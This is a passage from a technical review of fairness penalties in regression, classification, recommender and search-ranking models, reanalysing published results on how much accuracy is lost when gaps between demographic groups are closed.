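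At a weight of 4, the penalty closed between 65.4% and 66.6% of the gender gap in every period, but the increase in squared error shrank from 8.40% in 1980 to 1.25% in 2011–2015. The fraction closed depends only on the weight and the share of women, and the figures are consistent with a share between 38% and 47%. The increase in squared error also depends on the size of the pay gap relative to the model's ordinary error.

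When gender is a feature, changing the coefficient for being female closes the pay gap with the least added error, so we can estimate the original gap from how far that coefficient moved. At a penalty weight of 20, it moved by 0.375 in 1980 and by 0.176 in 2011–2015. This weight closes about 90% of the gap, so the original gaps must have been about 0.41 and 0.19 in log wages. Women therefore typically earned about 34% less than men in 1980 and 18% less in 2011–2015. The square of the gap fell by a factor of about 4.6, while the relative increase in error fell by a factor of 6.7. Most of the remaining difference must come from a larger ordinary error in the later period, because wages had become harder to predict from these features.

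A developer can therefore use the fraction of the gap closed on one data set as an estimate for another, if the group shares are similar and the model can use group membership. The loss of accuracy can't be estimated this way, because it can differ widely between data sets. Full gender parity would have raised the squared error by about 20% in 1980 and by less than 3% three decades later.

The penalty closed 52.7% of the age gap in 1980 and 51.0% in 1990, but only 45.3% to 46.8% after 2000, when it raised the error by 2.30% to 2.78%. It narrows gaps by changing the model's coefficients. Without a penalty, being aged 50 to 65 rather than in the youngest group adds 0.500 to the predicted log wage. At a penalty weight of 20, it adds only 0.149. The coefficient for being female changes sign between weights of 1 and 4. At a weight of 4, the model predicts a higher wage for some women than for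 men with the same education, age and region, which an employer might find hard to defend.

### Incomes in linear classifiers

Shi and colleagues also tested the penalty on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They trained two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a smoothed support-vector machine, on 36,177 people and tested them on 9,045. They left sex out of the features.

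For both classifiers, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 2 cut the gap between the shares of women and men predicted to earn over $50,000 by 41%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for logistic regression and 0.9 for the support-vector machine, or about 110 and 80 more wrong predictions among the 9,045 people in the test set. The difference of about 30 predictions is too small to show that the penalty reduces accuracy less for one classifier than for the other.

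The $f^2$ rule can't be applied directly here, because accuracy counts wrong decisions and the penalty acts on average scores. The penalty only approximates what the researchers wanted to equalise, so the fall in the decision gap was not guaranteed and is encouraging.

Because the classifiers did not take sex as an input, they could reach parity only through features related to it. Of the five numerical features whose coefficients Shi and colleagues show, weekly working hours had the largest change, a fall of 0.053. The coefficients for age, capital gains and capital losses fell by 0.009 to 0.013, and the one for education rose slightly. Long hours therefore raise a person's score less in the penalised model, for men and women alike.

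### Kamishima's experiments with ratings

Research on matrix factorisation had measured such costs more than ten years earlier. In their 2013 experiments, Kamishima and colleagues used mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. On 100,000 film ratings from 1 to 5, their ordinary model had an error of 0.750, while predicting the average rating for every film gave an error of 0.945. When they raised the weight on the squared gap from 0.01 to 100, the error rose only slightly.

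Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues repeated the test on a million ratings in *The Efficiency Improvement of Information-neutral Recommender System* (2014). They also reported the gap between the groups' average ratings in individual genres, before and after applying the penalty at a weight of 100. The table shows the six genres they selected for each comparison.

| Comparison | Genre | Gap in the data | Gap in penalised predictions | Change |
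|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older minus newer films | Animation | −0.040 | −0.300 | −0.260 |
| | Documentary | 0.113 | −0.121 | −0.234 |
| | Film noir | 0.238 | −0.036 | −0.274 |
| | Western | 0.524 | 0.263 | −0.261 |
| | Mystery | 0.563 | 0.296 | −0.267 |
| | Fantasy | 0.593 | 0.327 | −0.266 |
| Men minus women | Children's | −0.214 | −0.158 | +0.056 |
| | Musical | −0.213 | −0.151 | +0.062 |
| | Romance | −0.100 | −0.046 | +0.054 |
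| | Crime | 0.024 | 0.074 | +0.050 |
| | Film noir | 0.074 | 0.130 | +0.056 |
| | Western | 0.103 | 0.162 | +0.059 |

Within each comparison, the change in the last column is almost the same in every genre, about −0.26 for older films and about +0.06 for men. This suggests that the penalty only shifts each group's ratings by a constant, which, as noted earlier, is the easiest way for the model to close the gap. Kamishima and colleagues concluded that the penalty does more than this because the gap shrank in genres such as fantasy. But where a gap already had the opposite sign, as for animation, the shift made it larger. A constant shift doesn't reorder any viewer's list when the groups are women and men, but it moves newer films up the list when the groups are older and newer films.

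The sushi data show that part of the measured loss of accuracy can come from a change in the model. The 5,000 participants each gave their preferences for ten of 100 kinds of sushi, and the groups were teenagers and everyone else. The ordinary model had an error of 0.907. With the penalty at a weight of only 0.01, the error was 0.937, and at 100 it was slightly lower, at 0.931. If parity caused the loss, the error should have risen with the weight. A more likely cause is that the penalised model learns a separate full set of parameters for each group, so it has less data for each parameter, and ten answers per person is little data to begin with.

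The split mattered less on Flixster, a data set of 8.2 million film ratings, where the groups were the most-rated 1% of films and all the others. The error rose from 0.665 for the ordinary model to 0.669 at a penalty weight of 0.01 and 0.691 at 100. Most of the increase came at the higher weights, so the penalty is a more likely cause than the split.

For comparison, Kamishima and Akaho, in *Independence Enhanced Recommender System by a Post-Process Approach* (2016), trained an ordinary model without splitting it, then rescaled each group's predictions so that both groups had the overall average and standard deviation. The area in the table is the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predicted ratings, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The penalty weight was 100 throughout.

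| Data and groups | Error, ordinary | Error, mean matching | Error, rescaling | Area, ordinary | Area, mean matching | Area, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, older and newer films | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| MovieLens, women and men | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Flixster, popular and other films | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.650 | 0.142 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
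| Sushi, teenagers and others | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| Sushi, women and men | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Sushi, seafood and other kinds | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.331 | 0.200 | 0.229 |

Mean matching raised the error by 0.3% to 1.9%. The error rose least in the two comparisons with the smallest initial areas, both between women and men. Rescaling never had a higher error than mean matching, and each method came closer to equal distributions in three of the six comparisons. Rescaling is a good first choice for a developer who predicts ratings and can use group membership, since it takes no extra training.

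These errors are not precise to three decimals. The ordinary model does not use the groups, so its error on the sushi data should be the same in all three comparisons, but it ranges from 0.908 to 0.922. An increase of 0.003 could easily be due to chance. The increase also depends on the experimental settings. On Flixster, mean matching raised the error by 3.9% in the 2014 experiment and by 1.2% in the 2016 one. The two experiments used the same penalty weight but different numbers of parameters and regularisation strengths.

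For seafood, mean matching left 61% of the original area. Kamishima and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2018 with penalties that also cover the variance.

### Yao and Huang's alternatives

Yao and Huang proposed four alternatives to parity that compare prediction errors instead of predictions. For course $j$, let $w_j$ be the average prediction for the women who rated it minus their average actual rating, and let $m_j$ be the same quantity for men. Each measure is an average over all courses. The last column gives each measure's value if the model underestimates women's ratings of every course by 0.5 and overestimates men's by 0.5.

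| Measure | Averaged quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | $\lvert w_j - m_j\rvert$ | 1 |
| Absolute unfairness | $\big\lvert\,\lvert w_j\rvert - \lvert m_j\rvert\,\big\rvert$ | 0 |
| Underestimation unfairness | $\lvert \max(0,-w_j) - \max(0,-m_j)\rvert$ | 0.5 |
| Overestimation unfairness | $\lvert \max(0,w_j) - \max(0,m_j)\rvert$ | 0.5 |

Absolute unfairness is zero in the example because the errors are equally large for both groups, even though the model would steer women away from courses they like. Underestimation matters most when the harm comes from missed recommendations, such as when a strong student never hears of a suitable course. Overestimation matters when people waste time on poor recommendations.

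To test the measures, Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses. Some courses appealed mostly to women, some mostly to men, and the rest were in science and technology. Each rating was +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 was 0.8 if the course suited the student and 0.2 if it didn't. One in five women liked science and technology courses, compared with four in five men. Students mostly rated courses that their own gender tends to take. The researchers added each measure in turn, with equal weight, to the squared error of a matrix factorisation model. The table gives results on courses the students hadn't rated.

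| Penalty | Squared error | Value unfairness | Group-mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.362 |
| Group-mean gap | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.251 |
| Value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.324 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.321 |

The parity penalty had little effect on accuracy, since the rise of 0.007 is smaller than the paper's margin of 0.013. The simulation's design also helps explain why the penalty closed only 31% of the gap. If the three kinds of course are equally common, students' ratings average about 0.23 for women and 0.35 for men. The penalty acts on those ratings, so it has a gap of only 0.12 to close. The gap on unrated courses fell by 0.11, close to the maximum of about 0.12 that is possible if the model closes the gap in ratings by adding a constant to each group's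 predictions.

Such a shift would also explain the rise in value unfairness. The ordinary model probably predicted tastes that were too similar for women and men, so it underestimated how much women like the courses that appeal to women and overestimated how much they like the other two kinds. Raising all predictions for women by 0.11 relative to those for men reduces unfairness on the first kind of course and increases it on the other two, for a net increase of about 0.04. The measured increase was 0.048.

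Penalising value unfairness lowered the squared error by 59%. Because this penalty uses the actual ratings, it also pushes the model to fit them, most strongly where the ordinary loss has little effect. In the simulation, a course that appeals to men receives about 94 ratings from men and 24 from women. The ordinary loss counts every rating equally, so it mostly reflects the men's ratings. The penalty compares the women's average with the men's, so the women's 24 ratings together count as much as the men's 94. An average of 24 ratings is also much less noisy than a single rating of +1 or −1.

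The ordinary model also left plenty of room for improvement. Its squared error of 0.317 is barely better than the 0.36 a model would get by predicting 0 for every course, since the true expected rating in the simulation is always +0.6 or −0.6.

The advantage almost disappeared on real film ratings. Yao and Huang restricted the MovieLens data to five genres, which left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. Penalising value unfairness reduced it only from 0.234 to 0.223, and the squared error went from 0.887 to 0.886. Penalising one measure can also worsen another. A penalty on underestimation raised the gap between group means from 0.036 to 0.058.

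Later work has applied penalties on group errors to neural networks. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* uses one to predict employees' performance, adding the absolute average error in each group to the squared error. The researchers retrained the network over a grid of penalty weights and kept the smallest weight that met their fairness limits. Like value unfairness, this penalty allows groups to have different average predictions if their actual outcomes differ.

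### Small gaps and small costs

Dickens, Singh and Getoor (2020), in *HYPERFAIR*, repeated Yao and Huang's film experiment, where the parity penalty had cut the gap by 72% without raising the error, and got nearly the same result. The penalty cut the gap from 0.0371 to 0.0106, and the root-mean-square error stayed at 0.945. The finding is therefore reproducible, but it was almost inevitable, because closing such a small gap should in theory raise the error by too little to detect in these experiments.

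The accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends on how large the gap between group averages is relative to the model's ordinary error. The table gives the formula's results for three cases in which group membership is available to the model.

| Data | Gap divided by root-mean-square error | Rise in squared error at full parity |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, women and men | 0.04 | less than 0.04% |
| Wages, 2011–2015 | 0.3 | about 3% |
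| Wages, 1980 | 0.9 | about 20% |

A developer can calculate the ratio of the gap to the ordinary error before training with any penalty. If the gap is a tenth of the ordinary error, full parity raises the squared error by at most 0.25%, and if the two are equal, by up to 25%. The film results show that a model can close a small gap without other damage, but an employer or a lender can't use them to estimate how much parity would reduce accuracy on data with a large gap.

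In another experiment, Dickens and colleagues added a parity penalty to a recommender built from weighted rules, such as one that similar users give similar ratings. The gap between group averages fell only from 0.0270 to 0.0215, but the root-mean-square error rose from 0.931 to 0.945. The theoretical minimum rise for that reduction is less than a thousandth of the measured rise, so nearly all of the loss must have come from how the system computed its predictions. The error also varied about nine times as much between the five test splits as it had without the penalty, which suggests that the method failed on some of them.

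A percentage increase in error can make the loss of accuracy look very large when the original error is small. Petrulionyte and colleagues designed an artificial data set for testing penalties on neural networks and derived the exact error of a simple linear predictor on it. By their formulas, a penalty weight of 1 removes about half of the disparity and raises the squared error more than eightfold, from 0.032 to 0.271. But the outcome has a variance of about 6, so the predictor still explains 95% of the variation, down from 99%.

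## Measured accuracy costs in neural rankers and recommenders

For a linear model, a developer can calculate the accuracy lost to parity before training. No comparable formula exists for neural rankers, so developers have to measure the loss. Few published experiments add exactly the squared group-mean penalty to a neural ranking loss and report accuracy before and after. The closest experiments use neural networks that predict numbers, recommenders trained on film and music data, and a search ranker. DELTR's tests on students and experts used a linear ranker.

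### Neural networks that predict numbers

Petrulionyte and colleagues tested the variance form of the penalty on small neural networks with two hidden layers. In a simulation, they gave the network two useful features. The protected attribute affected the average of one feature but only the spread of the other. Mean parity requires the network to stop using the first feature but not the second. They trained the network at 17 penalty weights, with ten random starts for each. One of their two training procedures stayed close to the lowest possible error at almost every level of parity, but an adversary, which penalises any dependence on the attribute, did not.

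They then compared six methods on 21 public data sets, with 11 runs on each. At each of three limits on disparity, the method with the lowest error among those that met the limit won. One of their two procedures won most often at all three limits, although both had fewer labels for training their predictors than the other methods. The benchmark used ordinary numerical features as protected attributes, not real demographics.

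In the last test, the networks predicted violent crime using real data on 1,994 American communities. The attributes were ten percentages describing each community's ethnic, age and immigrant make-up. An older method with a closed-form solution did about as well over most of the range, and all the methods had similar errors at loose limits. Petrulionyte and colleagues report win rates and curves, which indicate which method loses the least accuracy but not the exact loss.

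### Average-score penalties in recommenders

In the closest test on ranked lists, *Fair Representation Learning for Recommendation* (2023), Zhao, Wu and colleagues compared their method, FairMI, with earlier ones, including Yao and Huang's penalty on the gap between women's and men's average scores. They added this penalty to matrix factorisation and the neural recommender LightGCN, both trained with a pairwise loss, and used data from MovieLens-1M and a sample of Lastfm-360K. They don't give the penalty's exact formula or weight.

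Each cell in the table gives NDCG for the top ten, followed by the parity gap. The gap compares how often each item appears in women's and men's top tens, and is zero when every item appears equally often in both.

| Data and model | No penalty | Average-score penalty | Adversary | FairMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, matrix factorisation | 0.194 / 0.285 | 0.190 / 0.219 | 0.190 / 0.168 | 0.202 / 0.138 |
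| Films, LightGCN | 0.203 / 0.294 | 0.198 / 0.230 | 0.197 / 0.152 | 0.213 / 0.134 |
| Music, matrix factorisation | 0.196 / 0.266 | 0.192 / 0.223 | 0.190 / 0.146 | 0.193 / 0.132 |
| Music, LightGCN | 0.197 / 0.286 | 0.197 / 0.245 | 0.190 / 0.138 | 0.198 / 0.131 |

The average-score penalty closed 14% to 23% of the gap and lowered NDCG by 0.3% to 2.3%. The adversary, which is trained to predict gender from a user's vector, closed 41% to 52% and lowered NDCG by 2.2% to 3.7%. On the film data, the adversary closed about twice as much of the gap as the penalty did, for a similar drop in NDCG.

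The penalty's weak effect on the lists fits the theory, because average scores can change without reordering anyone's list. Some items still change places as the gap closes, because both recommenders use a plain dot product and can't simply add a constant to a user's scores.

Zhao and colleagues argue that pursuing only independence from gender clearly lowers accuracy. FairMI first trains a network to predict gender from the items people chose, which gives each user a vector of gender-related information. It then learns a second vector for recommending, trained to share as little information as possible with the first. To protect accuracy, the second vector is also trained to keep as much as possible of the rest of the user's history. FairMI takes that history from the vectors of an ordinary recommender trained beforehand.

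FairMI closed about half of the gap in every row. NDCG rose by 4% to 5% on the film data. On the music data, it fell by 1.4% with matrix factorisation and barely changed with LightGCN. Zhao and colleagues removed each aim in turn on the film data to find out where the accuracy came from.

| Version | NDCG, matrix factorisation | Gap | NDCG, LightGCN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.194 | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.294 |
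| Only removes gender information | 0.189 | 0.159 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Only preserves the rest of the history | 0.203 | 0.176 | 0.214 | 0.210 |
| FairMI | 0.202 | 0.138 | 0.213 | 0.134 |

Removing gender information alone lowered NDCG by about 3%, so the loss that the researchers wanted to avoid is modest. The gain in accuracy came from the term that preserves the history, which a developer could use without any interest in parity. The version with only that term is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring the accuracy lost by removing gender information. Compared with that baseline, removing it lowered NDCG by about 0.5% and closed 21% of the remaining gap for matrix factorisation and 36% for LightGCN.

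### In-batch balancing for search

Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, added a penalty to a search ranker built on BERT. They grouped passages as leaning female or male by counting words such as "she" and "grandpa", and tested on questions without gendered words, such as "what is a synonym for beautiful?" The questions come from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches in which human annotators marked the relevant passage for each question, which the paper calls the clicked passage.

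For each query, let $R$ be the score of the clicked passage and $u$ the share of unclicked passages that rank no higher. The penalty compares $a = |R|\sqrt{u}$ between queries whose clicked passage leans male and queries whose clicked passage leans female. Because $u$ changes in jumps, gradient training responds only to $R$. The method therefore closely resembles the group-mean penalty, but it covers only clicked passages. It is meant to treat relevant passages alike, which is closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity.

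The researchers tried two versions. The pairwise-difference penalty takes every pair of one male-leaning and one female-leaning query in the batch, squares the difference and averages the squares. Some algebra shows what this adds up to:

$$\frac{1}{n_m n_f}\sum_{c,d}(a_c-a_d)^2 = (\bar a_m-\bar a_f)^2 + v_m + v_f ,$$

where $n_m$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of queries in the two groups, $\bar a_m$ and $\bar a_f$ the group averages, and $v_m$ and $v_f$ the variances within the groups. The penalty therefore remains positive when the averages are equal, and training can reduce it by making all clicked passages score alike. Larger batches don't help, because nothing divides the variances by the number of queries.

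The other version is the square of a t-statistic, which divides the squared gap by $v_m/n_m + v_f/n_f$, the squared gap expected from chance alone. (The printed formula squares the gap a second time.) Compressing the values doesn't lower this penalty, but training can lower it by spreading them out within each group.

Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and also tried learning the weight during training. The table gives results for two small versions of BERT, with two and four layers. The third column shows how many of the 126 test queries had the clicked passage in the top ten. The gap is the difference between the groups in the average share of unclicked passages ranked below the clicked one.

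| Model and penalty | NDCG, top 10 | Queries answered in top 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no penalty | 0.196 | 45 | 0.005 |
| Pairwise difference, best weight | 0.124 | 30 | 0.034 |
| Pairwise difference, learned weight | 0.143 | 34 | 0.033 |
| t-statistic, best weight | 0.198 | 44 | 0.001 |
| t-statistic, learned weight | 0.185 | 42 | 0.006 |
| Four layers, no penalty | 0.243 | 54 | 0.043 |
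| Pairwise difference, best weight | 0.236 | 48 | 0.034 |
| Pairwise difference, learned weight | 0.234 | 47 | 0.030 |
| t-statistic, best weight | 0.217 | 46 | 0.000 |
| t-statistic, learned weight | 0.234 | 49 | 0.022 |

The pairwise penalty lowered the two-layer model's NDCG by 37% while the gap grew. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the values and the larger number of male-leaning passages, which is consistent with the algebra. The t-statistic penalty did better, but their summary of "minimal degradation" is accurate only for the two-layer model. With four layers, the best weight eliminated the gap but lowered NDCG by 11% and lost eight of the 54 queries.

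A test set of 126 queries is too small for firm conclusions. If the share of outranked passages has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the queries divide evenly between the groups, the gap has a standard error of about 0.027. The two-layer model's starting gap of 0.005 could easily be chance, so closing 80% of it means little. The paper reports averages over ten runs, but every recall figure matches a whole number of queries out of 126, which is very unlikely for averages.

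The t-statistic also had uneven effects at the top of the list. Li and colleagues measured the imbalance between male and female words in the first results. In the four-layer model, this imbalance fell from 0.016 to 0.003 in the top five but rose from 0.011 to 0.012 in the top ten.

### A long-tail recommender with an adversary

*When Popularity Fails* uses a two-tower network to give rarely chosen items more exposure. The network encodes users and items separately as vectors. To describe a user, it draws extra items from the user's history, favouring rare ones and those from under-represented groups. Adversarial training then penalises vectors that reveal group membership. The item groups are 18 film genres in MovieLens-1M and authors in BookCrossing, a collection of book ratings.

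The table combines two of the paper's MovieLens experiments that use the same version of the model. Hit rate is the share of users whose most recent film, held back for testing, appears in their top ten. The exposure score is 1 when every genre gets equal exposure. It is easier to interpret than the parity score, which the paper defines for each genre separately and doesn't include a method for combining across genres.

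| Weight on the adversary | Hit rate, top 10 | Exposure score | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0792 | 0.595 | 0.415 |
| 0.001 | 0.0801 | 0.612 | 0.689 |
| 0.01 | 0.0755 | 0.573 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0.0698 | 0.523 | 0.530 |

Above an adversary weight of 0.001, accuracy and both fairness scores fall together. The researchers report that the best setting reduces utility by 2.1%, a figure that doesn't match their tables. Adding an adversary with a weight of 0.001 raises the hit rate by 0.0009, or about five of the 6,040 users, which is too few to count as a gain.

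The ordinary two-tower model has a hit rate of 0.0607 and an exposure score of 0.278. Most of the improvement over it comes from the extra history. Adding the adversary alone left the hit rate almost unchanged at 0.0615 and raised the parity score from 0.342 to 0.665, but raised exposure only to 0.310. Balanced sampling without the adversary raised exposure a lot and parity only a little, so a developer who measured only one of these scores would misjudge which component works.

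The paper also applied two re-ranking methods to the same data. FA\*IR raised the exposure score to 0.495 and lowered NDCG by 9.4% compared with the ordinary model. CPFair, which considers users and items together, raised the exposure score to 0.510 and lowered NDCG by 7.7%.

### Equalising training losses, and what happens when data are tampered with

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, penalised the difference between women's and men's average training losses. This penalty aims to serve both groups equally well, so it is not a parity penalty, but they report accuracy with and without it. They tested two recommenders: LightGCN, and NCF, which combines matrix factorisation with a small neural network. The table gives NDCG for the top 50, multiplied by 100, on MovieLens-1M and on a Last.fm data set with 587 listeners.

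| Data and model | Weight | Men, no penalty | Women, no penalty | Men, penalty | Women, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, NCF | 10 | 5.25 | 5.16 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| Films, LightGCN | 5 | 6.06 | 5.87 | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| Music, NCF | 1 | 24.64 | 24.44 | 26.08 | 26.13 |
| Music, LightGCN | 5 | 26.01 | 23.86 | 23.74 | 23.87 |

In two of the four cases, both groups got better lists. With NCF on the film data, the penalty narrowed a gap of only 0.09 but lowered both groups' NDCG by about 15%. With LightGCN on the music data, it closed 94% of a much larger gap by making men's lists worse, without improving women's.

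Wang and Ge then tested an attack that adds fake user profiles to the training data to make a recommender less fair. The attack widened the NDCG gap in all four penalised recommenders. On the film data the increases were small, from 0.05 to 0.08 and from 0.09 to 0.14. On the music data, the gap for penalised LightGCN rose from 0.13 to 3.41, close to the unpenalised model's 4.02 under the same attack. The paper reports an average increase of about 1,260%, which makes the effect look larger than it was because most of the starting gaps were tiny.

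A penalty can't correct for fake profiles, because it computes its group averages from data that includes them. A group-mean penalty would have the same weakness, although Wang and Ge didn't test one. A site that lets anyone open an account and state a gender should therefore measure the gap between gender groups on users it has reason to trust.

### Which results replicate

In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected 15 published methods for treating groups of users fairly and tried to rerun them. They succeeded with eight, several only after the original researchers sent code. They then tested these eight with the same procedure on MovieLens-1M and a Last.fm data set with 268 listeners, using gender and age as the protected attributes.

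One of the eight was Kamishima's matrix factorisation with mean matching. The table compares it with his later penalty on the Bhattacharyya distance. The distribution gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic described earlier.

| Data and groups | Error, ordinary | Error, mean matching | Distribution gap, ordinary | Distribution gap, mean matching | Distribution gap, Bhattacharyya penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
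| Films, gender | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Films, age | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Music, gender | 1.172 | 1.179 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Music, age | 1.172 | 1.184 | 0.124 | 0.042 | 0.047 |

Mean matching raised the root-mean-square error by 0.6% to 1.0%, a small loss of accuracy like the one Kamishima and colleagues had reported. Its effect on the distribution gap was less consistent, ranging from no change for gender on the film data to a 66% reduction for age on the music data.

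The Bhattacharyya penalty had almost exactly the same error as mean matching in all four rows, although it usually achieved more parity. Closing the gender gap in MovieLens ratings should raise the squared error by less than 0.04%, but the measured rise is about 1.6%. Parity itself is therefore probably not the main cause of the extra error. A more likely cause is that Kamishima's method learns separate parameters for each group, which also seemed to explain his results on the sushi data.

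Mean matching brings the groups' average scores closer together, but in three of the four cases it also widened the difference in error between them. For women and men on the film data, that difference grew from 0.029 to 0.048.

FairGo trains an adversary to remove gender and age from users' vectors in a graph network. The original paper reported better fairness without a significant loss of accuracy. In the replication on film ratings, the error changed little, from 0.895 to 0.892 for gender and to 0.908 for age. But the distribution gap fell only from 0.048 to 0.045 for gender and rose from 0.070 to 0.074 for age. When Zhao and colleagues used FairGo to rank items, it lowered NDCG by 10% on films and 14% on music and closed only 7% to 8% of the parity gap. The original paper measured fairness by how well a classifier could guess gender from the vectors, which is a poor guide to parity in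 the ranked lists.

Boratto and colleagues also applied a re-ranking method to NCF. NDCG on the film data stayed at 0.120, and the difference in NDCG between women and men fell from 0.018 to 0.015. Across all eight methods, accuracy usually changed little, but only a few methods substantially reduced unfairness. The larger changes in accuracy came from non-neural methods. One of these, which balances each user's neighbours by group, cut NDCG by more than 40% when the groups were based on age.

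Published claims of small accuracy losses were more dependable than claims of large fairness gains. The small losses and the less dependable gains may be connected, since a method that hardly changes the recommendations will hardly change their accuracy. Boratto and colleagues could not name a best method because many work only with particular recommenders.

### Comparing the costs

The table shows each relative loss of NDCG divided by the share of the gap closed. For Wang and Ge, NDCG is the average over women and men, weighted by the number of each. The NeuMF result is from the film-group experiment described earlier, with the full-list exposure penalty.

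| Study | Model and data | Target of the penalty | Change in NDCG | Gap closed | NDCG lost per 10% of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | LightGCN, films | average scores, women and men | −2.2% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LightGCN, music | average scores, women and men | −0.3% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LightGCN, films | gender in user vectors (adversary) | −2.7% | 48% | 0.6% |
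| Zhao and colleagues | LightGCN, music | gender in user vectors (adversary) | −3.7% | 52% | 0.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LightGCN, films | gender in user vectors (FairMI) | +5.1% | 54% | no loss |
| Li and colleagues | four-layer BERT, search | clicked passages (t-statistic) | −10.7% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Li and colleagues | four-layer BERT, search | clicked passages (pairwise) | −2.9% | 21% | 1.4% |
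| Wang and Ge | NCF, films | training losses, women and men | −15.1% | 44% | 3.4% |
| Wang and Ge | LightGCN, music | training losses, women and men | −5.3% | 94% | 0.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuMF, films | exposure of film groups | −0.5% | 26% | 0.2% |
| *When Popularity Fails* | two-tower network, films | genres (sampling and adversary) | +30.2% | 46% | no loss |

Only rows from the same study measure the same gap, so the last column is a rough guide across studies. It also makes methods that close little of the gap look better. If the quadratic rule for squared error held for NDCG, closing half of a gap would lose 2.5 times as much NDCG per 10% closed as closing a fifth. On the film data, the average-score penalty closes less of the gap than the adversary, so its loss per 10% should be smaller, but it is larger. The penalty acts on average scores, while the gap is measured on the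 ranked lists.

The most extreme figure, 3.4%, comes from the smallest starting gap. NCF served men and women almost equally well without a penalty, so the penalty had little to correct, but a large weight could still reduce accuracy. When a gap is that small, both the share of it closed and the accuracy lost per share depend heavily on chance.

The overall accuracy loss also depends on group sizes. When LightGCN's penalty on the music data made men's lists 8.7% worse and left women's unchanged, overall NDCG fell by 5.3% because men were 59% of the listeners with a known gender. If men had been 72% of those listeners, as they are of MovieLens users, the same change would have lowered it by 6.4%. If the women's lists had got worse instead, the overall loss would have been smaller with MovieLens's proportions than with the music data's.

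The accuracy loss also depends on whether the groups consist of users or items. A penalty on film groups changes the ranking directly, and accuracy falls little when the model can swap two films with nearly equal scores. Average scores for women and men are not so directly connected to the ranking. NeuMF's low figure fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a different model, penalty and measure.

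Some of the variation reflects how much work went into each method. Li and colleagues report the best of five weights, while the t-statistic with a learned weight closed only half as much of the gap in the four-layer model, possibly because training can reduce the total loss by lowering the penalty weight unless something prevents it. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Some methods explicitly protect accuracy. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026), for example, adds a smooth version of NDCG to the training loss.

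Much of the evidence also comes from one set of film ratings, MovieLens. In their 2023 survey of fairness for recommender users, Vassøy and Langseth counted 27 studies that used it, 22 of them with in-processing methods. The dataset is convenient because it includes users' gender and age, but film recommendations have lower stakes than hiring or lending decisions, and gaps between groups may be much larger in hiring data.

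All these studies measure accuracy on records of past behaviour. Zhao and colleagues count every rated film as a success, even one with a single star, so their NDCG measures how well a recommender predicts what people watched, whether or not they liked it. If a penalised recommender suggests a film that a woman would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a mistake. This makes the measured accuracy loss too high, especially where earlier recommendations had steered women and men towards different items. Boratto and colleagues add that a reduction in unfairness on such records may not carry over to live use. A site could check both the accuracy loss and the reduction in unfairness by showing the penalised lists to a random sample of its users and comparing their choices and ratings with those of other users.
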